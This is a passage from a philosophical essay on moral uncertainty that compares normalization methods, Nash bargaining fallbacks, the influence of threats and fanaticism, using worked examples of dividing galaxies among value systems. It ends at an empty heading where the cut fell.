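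Moorhouse and MacAskill think variance normalization is more plausible, and define it using a fixed prior distribution over outcomes. The prior has to be fixed because, if we recomputed the variance after the discovery, the linear view's standard deviation would grow in proportion to the stock, and its influence would shrink accordingly. This happened above, where the all-or-nothing view's threshold fell further under variance normalization than under range normalization.

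Suppose instead that we set the scale before learning how many galaxies there are. We give some prior probability to a stock of 1,000 and the rest to a stock of 100, then average each view's variance, or its range, over the two cases. The table shows the weight the all-or-nothing view then needs.

| Prior probability of 1,000 galaxies | Average range | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 50.5% |
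| 1% | 35.5% | 41.8% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

Each threshold stays the same whichever stock turns out to be real, so the discovery no longer changes anyone's influence. This is true whether we normalize by range or by variance. The objection is therefore a reason not to recompute the scale, but it is no reason to prefer variance once we have fixed the prior.

Variance is more sensitive than the range to unlikely large universes. For the linear view, a stock ten times as large has a variance a hundred times as large, so a 1% chance of 1,000 galaxies adds about as much to its average variance as the 99% chance of 100. A one-in-a-billion chance of a stock a billion times larger would only double the linear view's average range, but it would make the standard deviation calculated from its average variance about 32,000 times as large. Dividing by that standard deviation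 would reduce the linear view's influence by the same factor, even if the larger universe did not exist.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar worry in a note. If we knew nothing about the world, it would make sense for unbounded views to have most of their influence in worlds where we could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. They would then have very little influence in our world. A prior that allows for ever larger universes can even give the linear view an infinite variance, and so no influence, unless we ignore universes above some arbitrary size.

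### Options that nobody would choose

An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Arrow called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" because it is sensitive to such options. In Sophie's case, ten billion lives of agony are a dominated option, yet they account for half of the utilitarian scale.

Adding a losing proposal can change which of the others wins. Suppose the linear view has a weight of 80% and the satiable view 20%, and there are only two proposals for dividing 100 galaxies. One gives the linear view all 100, and the other gives it 90 and the satiable view 10. Each proposal is one view's best option and the other's worst, so the first wins by 80% to 20%. Now add a third proposal that gives the satiable view all 100. Neither view prefers this to the 90–10 division, but it extends the linear view's scale down to zero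 galaxies. Giving up ten galaxies now moves the linear view only a tenth of the way down its scale, which lowers the weighted sum by 0.08, while the satiable view's gain raises it by 0.2, so the 90–10 division wins.

Variance normalization has the same problem, as an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Abdullah administers a grant programme and has to choose between four applications. We can suppose he has equal credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

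| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also affects some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Without the migraine project, range normalization gives a weighted sum of 0.70 to the disease project and 0.50 to each of the other two. With it, the cash transfers win by 0.93 to the disease project's 0.91. The migraine project stretches the first theory's scale from 10 units to 70, which makes the differences between the good applications look small. Adding it also changes the winner from the disease project to the cash transfers under variance normalization. It is hard to believe that Abdullah should change his mind about two good applications because a third party has submitted a terrible one.

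One response is to fix the option set in advance. *Quantifying Inefficiency* reports that Dhillon and Mertens assume a "universal" set, large enough to contain each person's best and worst alternatives. Nobody can then change the scale by making a new proposal. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the result would still depend on whether the set contained certain dominated options, and it seems better for the result not to depend on that.

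*Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids the problem by leaving dominated options out of the calculation. The options that remain, including lotteries, form the Pareto frontier. Each party's scale runs from 0 at its worst point on the frontier to 1 at its best, and the rule adds up the results as before. The migraine project isn't on the frontier, so the disease project wins with or without it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a similar repair for variance normalization, equalizing variance over the frontier only.

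The paper derives its rule from six axioms. Under the relevant one, removing options does not change how the others compare, as long as each party's best option and its worst point on the frontier stay the same. If we replace the worst point on the frontier with the worst option overall, the same kind of proof gives ordinary range normalization. The two rules therefore differ only in how they define the bottom of each party's scale.

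This makes a large difference to the satiable view. Any division that gives it more than ten galaxies is dominated, because the extra galaxies are useful only to the linear view. On the frontier, the linear view receives between 90 and 100 galaxies, so its range is 10, the same as the satiable view's. The scale factor k falls from 10 to 1, and the satiable view needs a weight above 50% to be sure of its ten galaxies. The all-or-nothing view's k falls from 100 to 60, and it also needs more than 50%. With 1,000 galaxies, both thresholds stay at 50%, because the additional ways to favour the rival are all dominated. This rule therefore avoids the larger-universe objection here, but a satiable view with a weight of 49% gets nothing.

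These thresholds also depend on who else takes part. Suppose a second linear view with a tiny weight joins the division. Giving everything to this newcomer is now on the frontier, because any other division would be worse for it. The first linear view's scale therefore runs from 0 to 100 again, and k returns to 10. The satiable view then needs only about 9.1% of the combined weight of itself and the first linear view, as it did under ordinary range normalization. Leaving out dominated options keeps hopeless proposals from affecting the scale, but it can let a view with almost no supporters change how two other views compare, which Börgers and Choo's Separability axiom was meant to rule out.

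### Bargaining and the problem of small worlds

Bargaining rules don't need a common scale, but their results can depend on which decisions the parties bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who has two unrelated choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each cell lists the value on total utilitarianism first and on the common-sense theory second.

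| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose the theories bargain over each choice separately, and each theory gets its worse option if they fail to agree. If one theory's preferred option is chosen with probability p, the product of their gains is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. So Jenny should toss a coin for each choice. If the theories bargain over both choices at once, the product is largest when she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory then gets its preferred option in the choice that matters more to it. This outcome is worth 9 on both theories, compared with an expected value of 0 for tossing two coins.

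The grandest bargain would cover everything Jenny might do for the rest of her life, which is far too much to work out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a useful theory should give much the same answer for many smaller descriptions of a decision, and that Nash's rule fails this test. They call this the problem of small worlds. Plant also lists how grand the bargains should be as an open problem for bargaining.

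The weighted sum avoids the problem if it uses a fixed scale and the theories treat the choices as independent. On the scale in the table, letting two die is 1 unit worse on total utilitarianism and 19 units better on the common-sense theory, whichever charity gets the money. Jenny can therefore make each choice separately and still reach the best combination. Narrow normalization doesn't allow this, because it turns each choice into a tie, and if she had 51% credence in one theory, that theory would determine both choices.

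Dividing galaxies in stages can produce even larger differences. If the linear and all-or-nothing views bargain over all 100 galaxies at once, and would get nothing if they failed to agree, Nash's rule gives the all-or-nothing view an 83.3% chance of getting the 60 it needs. If they instead bargain over ten lots of ten galaxies, treating each lot in isolation, no lot is worth anything to the all-or-nothing view, so the linear view gets all 100.

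Defenders of bargaining could say that the grandest bargain is the correct one, even if nobody can work it out. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend broad normalization in a similar way. But a broad scale, once estimated, can be used for one decision at a time, whereas knowing that a grand bargain would be best doesn't tell Jenny what to do about her first choice until she knows what the theories could exchange for it.

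Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more practical reply, which they call decisionism. The options in a bargain should be all the plans the person can decide on at the time. No one can settle on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. She should therefore treat the two choices as one, letting two die and supporting work on extinction risk.

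Decisionism gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it does not specify exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan. This matters because two people with the same credences and choices could get different answers if one of them could plan further ahead. For groups, the natural equivalent is whatever they can settle in a single agreement. Groups that can negotiate over all 100 galaxies at once would then have to do so, and the all-or-nothing view would keep its chance of 60. But the linear view does better when the galaxies come up in small lots, so its supporters would have a reason to make a comprehensive agreement hard to reach.

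## Choosing zero points and fallback outcomes

What would happen to the galaxies without an agreement affects the bargain from the start. Nash's rule multiplies the parties' gains over this fallback, so the fallback serves as each party's zero, while a weighted sum has no such reference point.

Nash's rule selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, so moving one party's fallback can reverse the choice. Changing a party's unit can't, though it can reverse the choice made by a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on fallbacks. For example, suppose one option gives the two parties utilities of 4 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 6. If both fallbacks are 0, the products are 16 and 12, and Nash's rule selects the first option. If the second party would instead get 3 without an agreement, its gains are 1 and 3, the products are 4 and 6, and the rule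 selects the second option.

A sum depends on each system's unit, while a Nash product depends on each system's zero. The zero can still affect a sum indirectly. One common way to fix the unit is to pick two outcomes and give them the same two numbers, such as 0 and 1, on every system, so moving the zero to a different outcome changes the unit.

### Three utilitarian views and two gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much these anchors matter, using three utilitarian views about the long-term future held with equal credence. Value has no limits on the first view, both an upper and a lower limit on the second, and only an upper limit on the third. A "common-sense utopia" is a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of the things people now want.

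| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The choice is between two gambles. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The safety-focused option has expected values of about 0.05, 0.77 and 0.77, in the order of the table's columns, and the upside-focused option has 0.6, 0.6 and −999.3.

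If we average these numbers as they stand, the safety-focused option scores 0.53 and the upside-focused option scores −332.7, which is far worse than certain extinction. This result comes almost entirely from the view with only an upper limit. Replacing its −10,000 with any figure below about −3.1 would still favour safety.

But the table's numbers already assume that the three views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction. We could instead assume that they agree on how much better the best future is than the worst, which is a form of range normalization, and divide the first two columns by 2 and the last by 10,001. Or we could assume that they agree on how much worse the worst future is than extinction, and divide the last column by 10,000.

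Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the content of the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit both count each additional bad thing as equally bad, and they agree on every choice that involves only bad things. So it seems natural to give them the same scale for bad outcomes. The two views with an upper limit agree on every choice between good futures, and any reason for putting that limit in a particular place seems to apply equally to both. So they get the same scale for good outcomes. Matching the scales in these two ways multiplies everything in the first column by 10,000 and leaves the other columns unchanged.

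In the next table, extinction is at 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. The last column shows how likely the best future must be for a gamble between it and extinction to be as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Chance as good as common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
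| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −332.7 | 53.3% |
| Worst to best | 0.137 | 0.167 | 40.0% |
| Worst to extinction | 0.273 | 0.367 | 40.0% |
| Pairwise comparison | 167.5 | 1,667 | 0.026% |

The first two rows both use the best future as one anchor, and changing the other anchor from extinction to the worst future reverses the recommendation. Under the pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option is about ten times as good as the safer one, and we should give up a guaranteed utopia for about a 1 in 4,000 chance of something better.

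The pairwise scale has some independent support. It makes common-sense utopia worth 1 on the view without limits and 0.8 on the other two, so the views nearly agree about a modest amount of good. But this depends on common-sense utopia being 0.0001 times as good as the best future on the view without limits, and that figure only illustrates a very small number. If it were a billionth instead, common-sense utopia would be worth 0.00001 on that view and still 0.8 on the others. Someone who thought the views should agree about common-sense utopia would then want a scale 80,000 times as large for the view without limits. Both ways of linking the scales appeal to the content of the views, and nothing in the method decides between them.

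Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalization makes the two options nearly equal, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead. This result depends on the prior over outcomes. If we use the numbers in the table and give each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. If we give the worst future only 1% and the others 33% each, the safety-focused option wins by 0.59 to 0.51. Making the worst future less likely reduces the standard deviation of utilities under the view with only an upper limit, so that view's very low utility for the worst future counts for more after normalization.

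Moorhouse and MacAskill reject using two fixed outcomes to normalize utilities because the result would depend on the size of the universe. But the two methods they prefer recommend different options in their example.

### Equal slopes at a poverty line

Economists face a similar choice of anchors when they compare people. Fleurbaey and Zuber criticize two versions of the 0-to-1 scale in *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021). The first sets a person's worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but there may be no best outcome if more income is always better. The second, which they credit to Matthew Adler, sets the worst outcome at 0 and the poverty line at 1.

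Adler's version can favour the wrong person at the poverty line. Suppose the line is an income of 10, and two people have utilities of √x and x. Scaling both to 1 at the line gives √(x/10) and x/10. A little extra income at the line then adds half as much to the total if it goes to the first person, who is more risk-averse, than if it goes to the second. So the rule gives priority to the second person just above the line over the first person just below it.

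Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's utility function the same level and the same slope at the poverty line. If everyone is averse to risk, extra income then adds more to total utility when it goes to someone below the line than when it goes to someone above it. For example, suppose the poverty line is 10 and we scale the utilities ln x and √x to have a slope of 1 there. If there is 40 to divide, the person with logarithmic utility gets 15.6 and the other gets 24.4. If there is only 16, they get 8.6 and 7.4. In general, the rule lifts everyone to the line if there is enough to do so, and otherwise gives nobody more than the line. The more risk-averse person gets more when resources are scarce and less when they are plentiful.

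The common level doesn't affect how a fixed group divides its resources, but it matters when comparing populations with different members. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider risk aversion a burden, so they think a more risk-averse person with the same income should never count as better off. Giving everyone's utility the same level and slope at the line ensures this, whereas scaling utility from worst to best counts the more risk-averse person as better off.

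To use this method on value systems, we would need a number of galaxies to serve as the poverty line. Using each system's fair share would make the method circular. If every system has diminishing returns and an extra galaxy is worth the same to each of them at its fair share, moving a galaxy from one system to another can only lower the total, so maximizing the total returns the shares we started with.

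A lower line avoids the circle, but someone has to justify the number, and that number would again determine how much a logarithmic view gets. A poverty line for people can rest on facts about food and shelter that don't depend on anyone's preferences. A value system doesn't need food or shelter, but its supporters do, so we could set the line at whatever they need to live well. Those needs would be a reason to guarantee them the galaxies required to meet them, but it is hard to see why they should determine how much a further galaxy is worth to their values.

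The method also works poorly for views whose returns don't diminish smoothly. The satiable view has a slope of 1 below ten galaxies and 0 above. If the line is below ten, k is 1 and all divisions that give this view up to ten galaxies tie. The all-or-nothing view has a slope of 0 everywhere except at the jump, so no line can give it a scale.

### What each fallback gives the all-or-nothing view

For Nash's rule, the fallback does the work that the unit does in a sum. Suppose the linear and all-or-nothing views have equal weight and agree on a lottery. With probability p, the all-or-nothing view gets the 60 galaxies it needs, and otherwise the linear view gets all 100. If the linear view would expect L galaxies without an agreement and the all-or-nothing view would have a chance q of success, the product of the gains is

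(p − q) × (100 − 60p − L)

This is largest when p is halfway between q and (100 − L)/60. If the fallback is no galaxies for anyone, L and q are both 0, so p is half of 100/60, or 83.3%. If the fallback is a fair draw for everything, L is 50 and q is 50%, so p is halfway between 50% and 83.3%, or 66.7%. If the fallback is 50 galaxies for each view, L is 50 but q is 0, because 50 galaxies are useless to the all-or-nothing view. In that case, p is 41.7%.

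The table adds two variants, and also shows what the satiable view would get if it bargained with the linear view instead.

| Fallback | All-or-nothing view's chance of 60 galaxies | Linear view's expected galaxies | Satiable view's galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 83.3% | 50 | 10 |
| A draw, and the winner takes all 100 | 66.7% | 60 | 10 |
| A draw, and the winner takes only what it can use | 50% | 70 | 5 |
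| Each view's worst point on the Pareto frontier | 50% | 70 | 5 |
| Equal split | 41.7% | 75 | at least 10 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several of these fallbacks and would judge them by the advice they lead to. When one person is unsure between moral theories, no actual negotiation takes place, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. One candidate is the "anti-utopia" point, where every theory gets the worst result available by its own standards, which for the galaxies means that nobody gets anything.

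If the anti-utopia point is based on all the options, terrible proposals can change which option the bargain selects. Among Abdullah's grant applications that aren't dominated, the lowest value is 10 on the theory that counts all animals and 0 on the theory that counts only humans. From that point, Nash's rule selects the disease project, whose gains of 5 and 9 have a product of 45. But adding the migraine project lowers the first theory's worst result to −50. The disease project's product is then 65 × 9 = 585, and the cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a reason to use only the Pareto frontier. In the galaxies example, however, the frontier version of the point gives the satiable view only five of the ten galaxies it wants, because no efficient division gives the linear view fewer than 90.

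Another of their candidates is the random draw, which they note isn't well defined if a theory is indifferent between several best options. The all-or-nothing view, for example, is indifferent between taking 60 galaxies and taking 100. But its chance of success in the final agreement is 50% if it would take 60 in the draw and 66.7% if it would take 100, so it does better in the bargain if it would have wasted 40 galaxies.

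Lloyd objects to choosing a fallback on the basis of its results and, like Kaczmarek and colleagues, starts from what each theory owns. A lottery as the fallback would weaken views with diminishing returns, as in Lloyd's example of the donor. But it would help the all-or-nothing view, on which an even chance of all 100 galaxies is better than a certain 50.

Yet both theories also use a draw when the options are indivisible. The galaxies can be divided but the all-or-nothing project can't, so it isn't obvious which fallback should apply. Ownership of the galaxies seems the better choice, because the galaxies are what is being divided, and a view shouldn't get a more favourable fallback just because a small share has no value on that view.

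When the parties are real agents, one possible fallback is the outcome if each acted alone. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein considers this choice natural but finds a problem with it when there are more than two parties. In one example, three parties would get 5, 5 and 15 by acting alone, and could get 6, 6 and 17 if they all cooperated. But the first two could get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which would leave the third with 5. The third party therefore can't insist on at least 15, even though it would get that if nobody cooperated. Treutlein suggests a fallback that allows for efficient deals among the other parties but excludes threats.

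### How a fallback of conflict rewards threats

In 1953, Nash extended the theory to parties that can choose their own fallbacks. Before they bargain, each commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and chooses this to improve its share of the final agreement. Treutlein illustrates the result with a game like the following, in which each cell gives the first party's utility and then the second's. (The names of the actions are added here.)

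| | Second cooperates | Second competes | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **First competes** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement or any threats, both parties compete and each gets 3. From this fallback, Nash's rule selects cooperation, which gives each party 4. But suppose the second party commits to attacking if the talks fail. This lowers the first party's fallback by 6, to −3, and the second party's by only 1, to 2, which greatly weakens the first party's bargaining position. Nash's rule now selects an agreement worth 2.5 to the first party and 4.75 to the second. Nobody attacks, but the first party gets less than the 3 it would have received without negotiations.

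One of Nash's axioms for this solution is that a party never benefits from losing some of its options. In the example, however, the first party would gain if it lost the ability to negotiate.

Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt that such threats should set the fallback. A threat works only if the party can credibly commit to an action that would be against its own interests once the talks had failed, and people often can't. Rational agents should arguably also refuse to give in to coercion. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay about a related bargaining rule, similarly argues that the other side chooses to hurt you only because it knows that you will split the gains evenly afterwards. If you wouldn't, it would have no reason to hurt you, so a credible fallback should consist of what each party would really want to do.

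This objection works well against bluffs, but less well against threats from parties that can bind themselves in advance. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible, which would help people with different values to trade. A group that could bind itself to a contract could presumably also bind itself to carrying out a threat.

The all-or-nothing view would be in a strong position to make threats. Suppose each view owns 50 galaxies, but the all-or-nothing view can destroy the linear view's share if they fail to agree. The fallback then leaves both views with nothing of value, and the all-or-nothing view's chance of getting its 60 galaxies doubles from 41.7% to 83.3%. The linear view can't make a similar threat, because the all-or-nothing view already gets no value from its own 50 galaxies. Each galaxy that the all-or-nothing view can credibly threaten to destroy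 raises its chance by about 0.8 percentage points.

The holders of two linear views can threaten each other. If they own 60 and 40 galaxies, they have nothing to gain from a bargain and keep what they have. But suppose the first can start a conflict in which it would lose 10 galaxies and the second would lose 30. The fallback is then 50 and 10, and Nash's rule without weights splits the remaining 40 evenly, giving them 70 and 30. In this case, a threat benefits the side making it whenever the other side would lose more if it were carried out.

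A severe enough threat can even give everything to a view with very little weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the weighted product permits this if the fallback is much worse for the more credible theory and hardly worse for the less credible one. Suppose 100 galaxies are to be divided between two linear views with weights of 99% and 1%. Suppose also that, compared with receiving nothing, failing to agree would be no worse for the second view but would be worse for the first by the value of more than 9,900 galaxies. The second view then gets all 100. Such a fallback is possible if a conflict could create something terrible by the first view's standards.

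In Forethought's example of this kind of threat, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to make such threats and could therefore lose most of what they own, even if nobody carries out a threat. If some threats are carried out, the losses could be much larger, especially on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones.

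Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities doesn't depend on a fallback outcome, so no one can influence the result by threatening to make the fallback worse. Bargaining from fair shares is also protected if the rules exclude threats. The rules can do this for one person's moral uncertainty, because a moral theory can't destroy anything. Rival groups would need an institution that enforces their shares even when talks fail. Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Groups would have less reason to accept it the more they could gain from threats.

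## Which methods give larger shares to high-stakes views

A view with little weight can win resources through threats, but only if its supporters have the power to carry them out. Under a weighted sum, a high-stakes view can win just as much without that power, because it assigns much larger differences in value than its rivals do. The size of this advantage depends on the normalization method and on what makes the stakes high.

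A view might value resources without limit, as the linear view does. It might assign enormous values, like an amplified linear view on which every galaxy is worth 1,000 times as much. It might prohibit an act such as lying almost regardless of the benefit. Or it might value only one rare outcome.

### The running example in one table

The table shows how much weight a rival view needs against the linear view to be guaranteed all the galaxies it can use, when there are 100 to divide. The last column uses the amplified linear view instead.

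| Rule | Satiable view (10 galaxies) | All-or-nothing view (60) | Amplified linear view (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 9.1% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Variance | 5.7% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Borda | 15.4% | 54.3% | 50% |
| Range over the Pareto frontier | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shared unit | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| My Favourite Theory | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ownership | 10% | 60% | 100% |

The range, variance and Borda methods count every division of resources equally here. The shared unit is one ordinary galaxy for the satiable and amplified views, and the all-or-nothing project is worth 60 such galaxies. Under ownership, each view keeps a share of the resources equal to its weight. The weighted Nash product gives the same shares if no view would get anything without an agreement.

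Only the shared unit gives a view a larger share because it assigns enormous magnitudes. Under that rule, the amplified view receives everything even with a weight of 0.1%, because 1,000 times that weight exceeds the combined weight of the other views. The other rules would give the same result if each galaxy were worth a million times as much, or half as much.

The linear view, which values resources without limit, needs a weight of 94.3% under variance normalization or 90.9% under range normalization to get all 100 galaxies and leave none for the satiable view. With a shared unit, it needs only a little over 50%. Variance and range normalization stretch the satiable view's small scale until its ten galaxies count for more than ten of the linear view's. Someone who wants to limit the influence of insatiable views therefore has a reason to prefer these two rules, at least if large shares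 are as common among the options as small ones.

Ownership protects every low-weight view from losing everything. A linear view with a weight of 20% gets 20 galaxies when the other view is also linear, while every other rule in the table gives it none unless it claims higher stakes. This protection disadvantages the all-or-nothing view, which needs a weight of 60% to be certain of its project, though a lottery can give it a chance with less.

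### A tiny credence in a near-absolute ban on lying

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The case shows how each method treats an almost absolute ban, though it doesn't involve dividing resources. The paper uses a near-absolutist view because a strictly absolute ban is hard to represent by a number.

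Suppose both views value a life equally, and we add their values without normalizing. A lie that saves n people gains n lives on either view, but on the near-absolutist view the lie itself is also as bad as losing 10^100 lives. If the person's credence in that view is one in a million, the expected loss is 10^94 lives. The person may therefore lie only to save more than 10^94 people, far more than have ever lived. Lying to save ten billion people would be permitted only if the credence in near-absolutism were below one in 10^90.

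Under range normalization, the near-absolutist scale has a length of 1, and the lie loses almost all of it. If the utilitarian scale spans 20 billion lives, as it did for Sophie, saving n people gains n/20 billion. The lie is then permissible if it saves more than about 20,000 people. This is far below 10^94, but still a high threshold for someone who is almost certain that lying is fine in such cases. If the utilitarian scale were a hundred times as long, the lie would have to save about two million people.

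Variance normalization permits lying more readily. On the figures used for Sophie, where half of all options involve a lie, lying is two standard deviations worse than not lying, and each standard deviation is equivalent to 1,000 lives on the utilitarian's scale. At a credence of one in a million, the lie counts as much as the loss of 0.002 lives, so the person may lie to save even one life.

The figure of 10^100 doesn't affect either normalized result. But under variance normalization, the result depends on how rare lies are. If one option in a million involves a lie, lying is about 1,000 standard deviations worse, and the lie must save at least one person. If one option in a trillion involves a lie, the lie must save about 1,000 people.

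### When a view cares about one rare outcome

The same calculation works for any view that cares only about whether a certain outcome occurs. Give the outcome a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and let p be the measure of the options that bring it about. The mean is then p, and the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

After variance normalization, the gap between getting the outcome and missing it is therefore

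1 / √(p(1 − p))

The gap is 2 when p is one half, about 10 when p is 1%, and about 1,000 when p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p approaches zero. Range normalization always sets the gap at 1.

When we counted every division equally, the linear view's scale, from no galaxies to 100, was 3.46 standard deviations long. If a view cares about a one-in-a-million outcome that requires all 100 galaxies, a weight of about 0.35% is enough to give it all 100 over the linear view. Under range normalization, it would need a weight of more than half. A view can therefore gain influence under variance normalization because the outcome it cares about is rare, much as it can under an unnormalized sum because its utilities are enormous. The same effect explains why a project that needed 90 galaxies did better than one that needed 70.

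A defender of variance normalization can reply that such a view has no influence on anything else. If we pick two options at random, the chance that they differ on the outcome is 2p(1 − p), and the squared gap in normalized utility when they do is 1/(p(1 − p)). The product is always 2, so although the view counts for more when a rarer outcome is at stake, its average influence is the same, and equal say requires no more than that. This is somewhat reassuring over a lifetime of decisions, but if there is only one stock of galaxies to divide, the other views may have no later chance to recover their losses.

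### Unbounded views and the size of the universe

Unbounded views, which value resources without limit, can also gain from rarity. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on the approaches to comparison they find most plausible, these views should have more influence than bounded ones on choices between futures that are better than extinction.

Their figures show why. The unbounded view rates common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the best feasible future at 1, while the bounded views rate them at 0.8 and 1. All of the views rate extinction at 0. Suppose we leave out the worst future and the prior gives extinction a probability of 50%, common-sense utopia 49% and the best future 1%. The distance from extinction to the best future is then about 10 standard deviations on the unbounded view and 2.5 on the bounded ones. The distance is greater on the unbounded view because hardly anything matters on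 that view except the best future, which is improbable.

In the table, the linear view did badly against the satiable view because large shares were not rare. So whether variance normalization favours insatiable views depends on how likely the outcomes they value most are under the prior.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite an argument from trade to support their worry that unbounded views should have little influence in a universe like ours. If the value systems could have bargained before anyone knew how large the universe was, unbounded views, which value resources without limit, would have given up influence in small universes to get more in large ones.

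For example, suppose the linear and all-or-nothing views each own half of the galaxies, and it is equally likely that there are 100 or 1,000. Without a trade, the linear view has 50 or 500, an average of 275. The all-or-nothing view needs 60 galaxies, so it succeeds only in the larger universe, where it has 440 to spare. If it trades those 440 for the linear view's 50 in the smaller universe, it succeeds in both. The linear view then has either no galaxies or 940, an average of 470, so both views expect to gain from the trade.

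The online essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers the same kind of deal for total utilitarianism. A total utilitarian should have traded influence in our universe for influence in universes with far more resources, so it might be rational to act as if the deal had taken place. The essay notes that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

There is good reason not to honor the deal, because nobody made it. Supporters of the linear view would give up real galaxies in return for galaxies in a universe that may not exist. The argument for a deal is much stronger among groups that still don't know how many galaxies they can reach. They could sign a real contract now, which would give supporters of the linear view a real chance of being better off.

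### Baker on fanaticism

Most of the debate about fanaticism concerns enormous magnitudes. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that these magnitudes are a serious problem for maximizing expected choice-worthiness, and that neither of the two main replies from its defenders solves the problem.

Baker's simplest case has two options, which we can call A and B.

| | Moderate theory (99.999%) | Fanatical theory (0.001%) |
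|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The weighted sum is about 10 for A and 15 for B, so the rule selects B although the agent is almost certain that A is better. If a theory has infinite stakes, even a tiny credence in it gives its favoured option an infinite expected value. If the agent also has some credence in a theory on which the same option is infinitely bad, the sum is undefined and the rule doesn't select an option. Some philosophers use a different arithmetic for infinite numbers, which can restore an answer, but the theory with infinite stakes then determines it.

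MacAskill and colleagues reply that whatever turns out to be the best solution for uncertainty about facts can also be applied to moral uncertainty. Baker examines several candidates and finds that they don't transfer easily.

One way to keep high-stakes views from dominating the division is to put a limit on value. This doesn't solve the problem for anyone with even a little credence in a theory that has no such limit, such as total utilitarianism.

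Another is to keep each theory's values but apply a curve that flattens out before adding them. Baker tries

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

which is close to x for small values and never rises above 100. The fanatical theory's million becomes 100, and A now wins by about 10 to 5. But the curve also hides differences that seem important. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and nothing on its rival, while another is worth 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. Both numbers become almost exactly 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, although the first has nearly ten times as much expected value before we apply the curve. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same thing would happen again with larger numbers.

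The agent may also doubt that such caution is appropriate. If she has some credence in the rule without the curve, the choice between the two rules will seem to have far higher stakes under that rule than under the one with the curve. Fanaticism then returns in the choice between rules, unless there is a reason to ignore doubts about which rule is right.

A third candidate lets us ignore possibilities that we know to be false, such as a stranger's claim to have godlike powers. Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. An amplified version of a theory gives the same verdicts as the original, for the same reasons, so we can't rule it out with the arguments we normally use to choose between moral theories.

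The defenders' other reply is to normalize, which does stop theories from dominating by assigning enormous stakes to our choices, but Baker objects that it goes too far. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion modelled on a film character, which teaches that we should take it easy. It seems that she should put much more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives the two views equal influence.

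Baker concludes that normalization makes the rule "entirely insensitive" to intuitive differences in stakes. This is true of differences between theories, but on a fixed scale, some decisions can still matter more than others within a theory. If donations matter unusually much on Singer's view and free evenings matter unusually much to a Dudeist, Singer's view can prevail on donations and Dudeism on evenings. But each theory gets as much influence overall as it would if all the theories had the same amount at stake, which Baker finds implausible.

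One could also accept fanaticism. Baker points out that we would then have to search for theories with ever larger infinities at stake, which would lead us from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, and we would have to live by whatever we found.

### Lives or Souls

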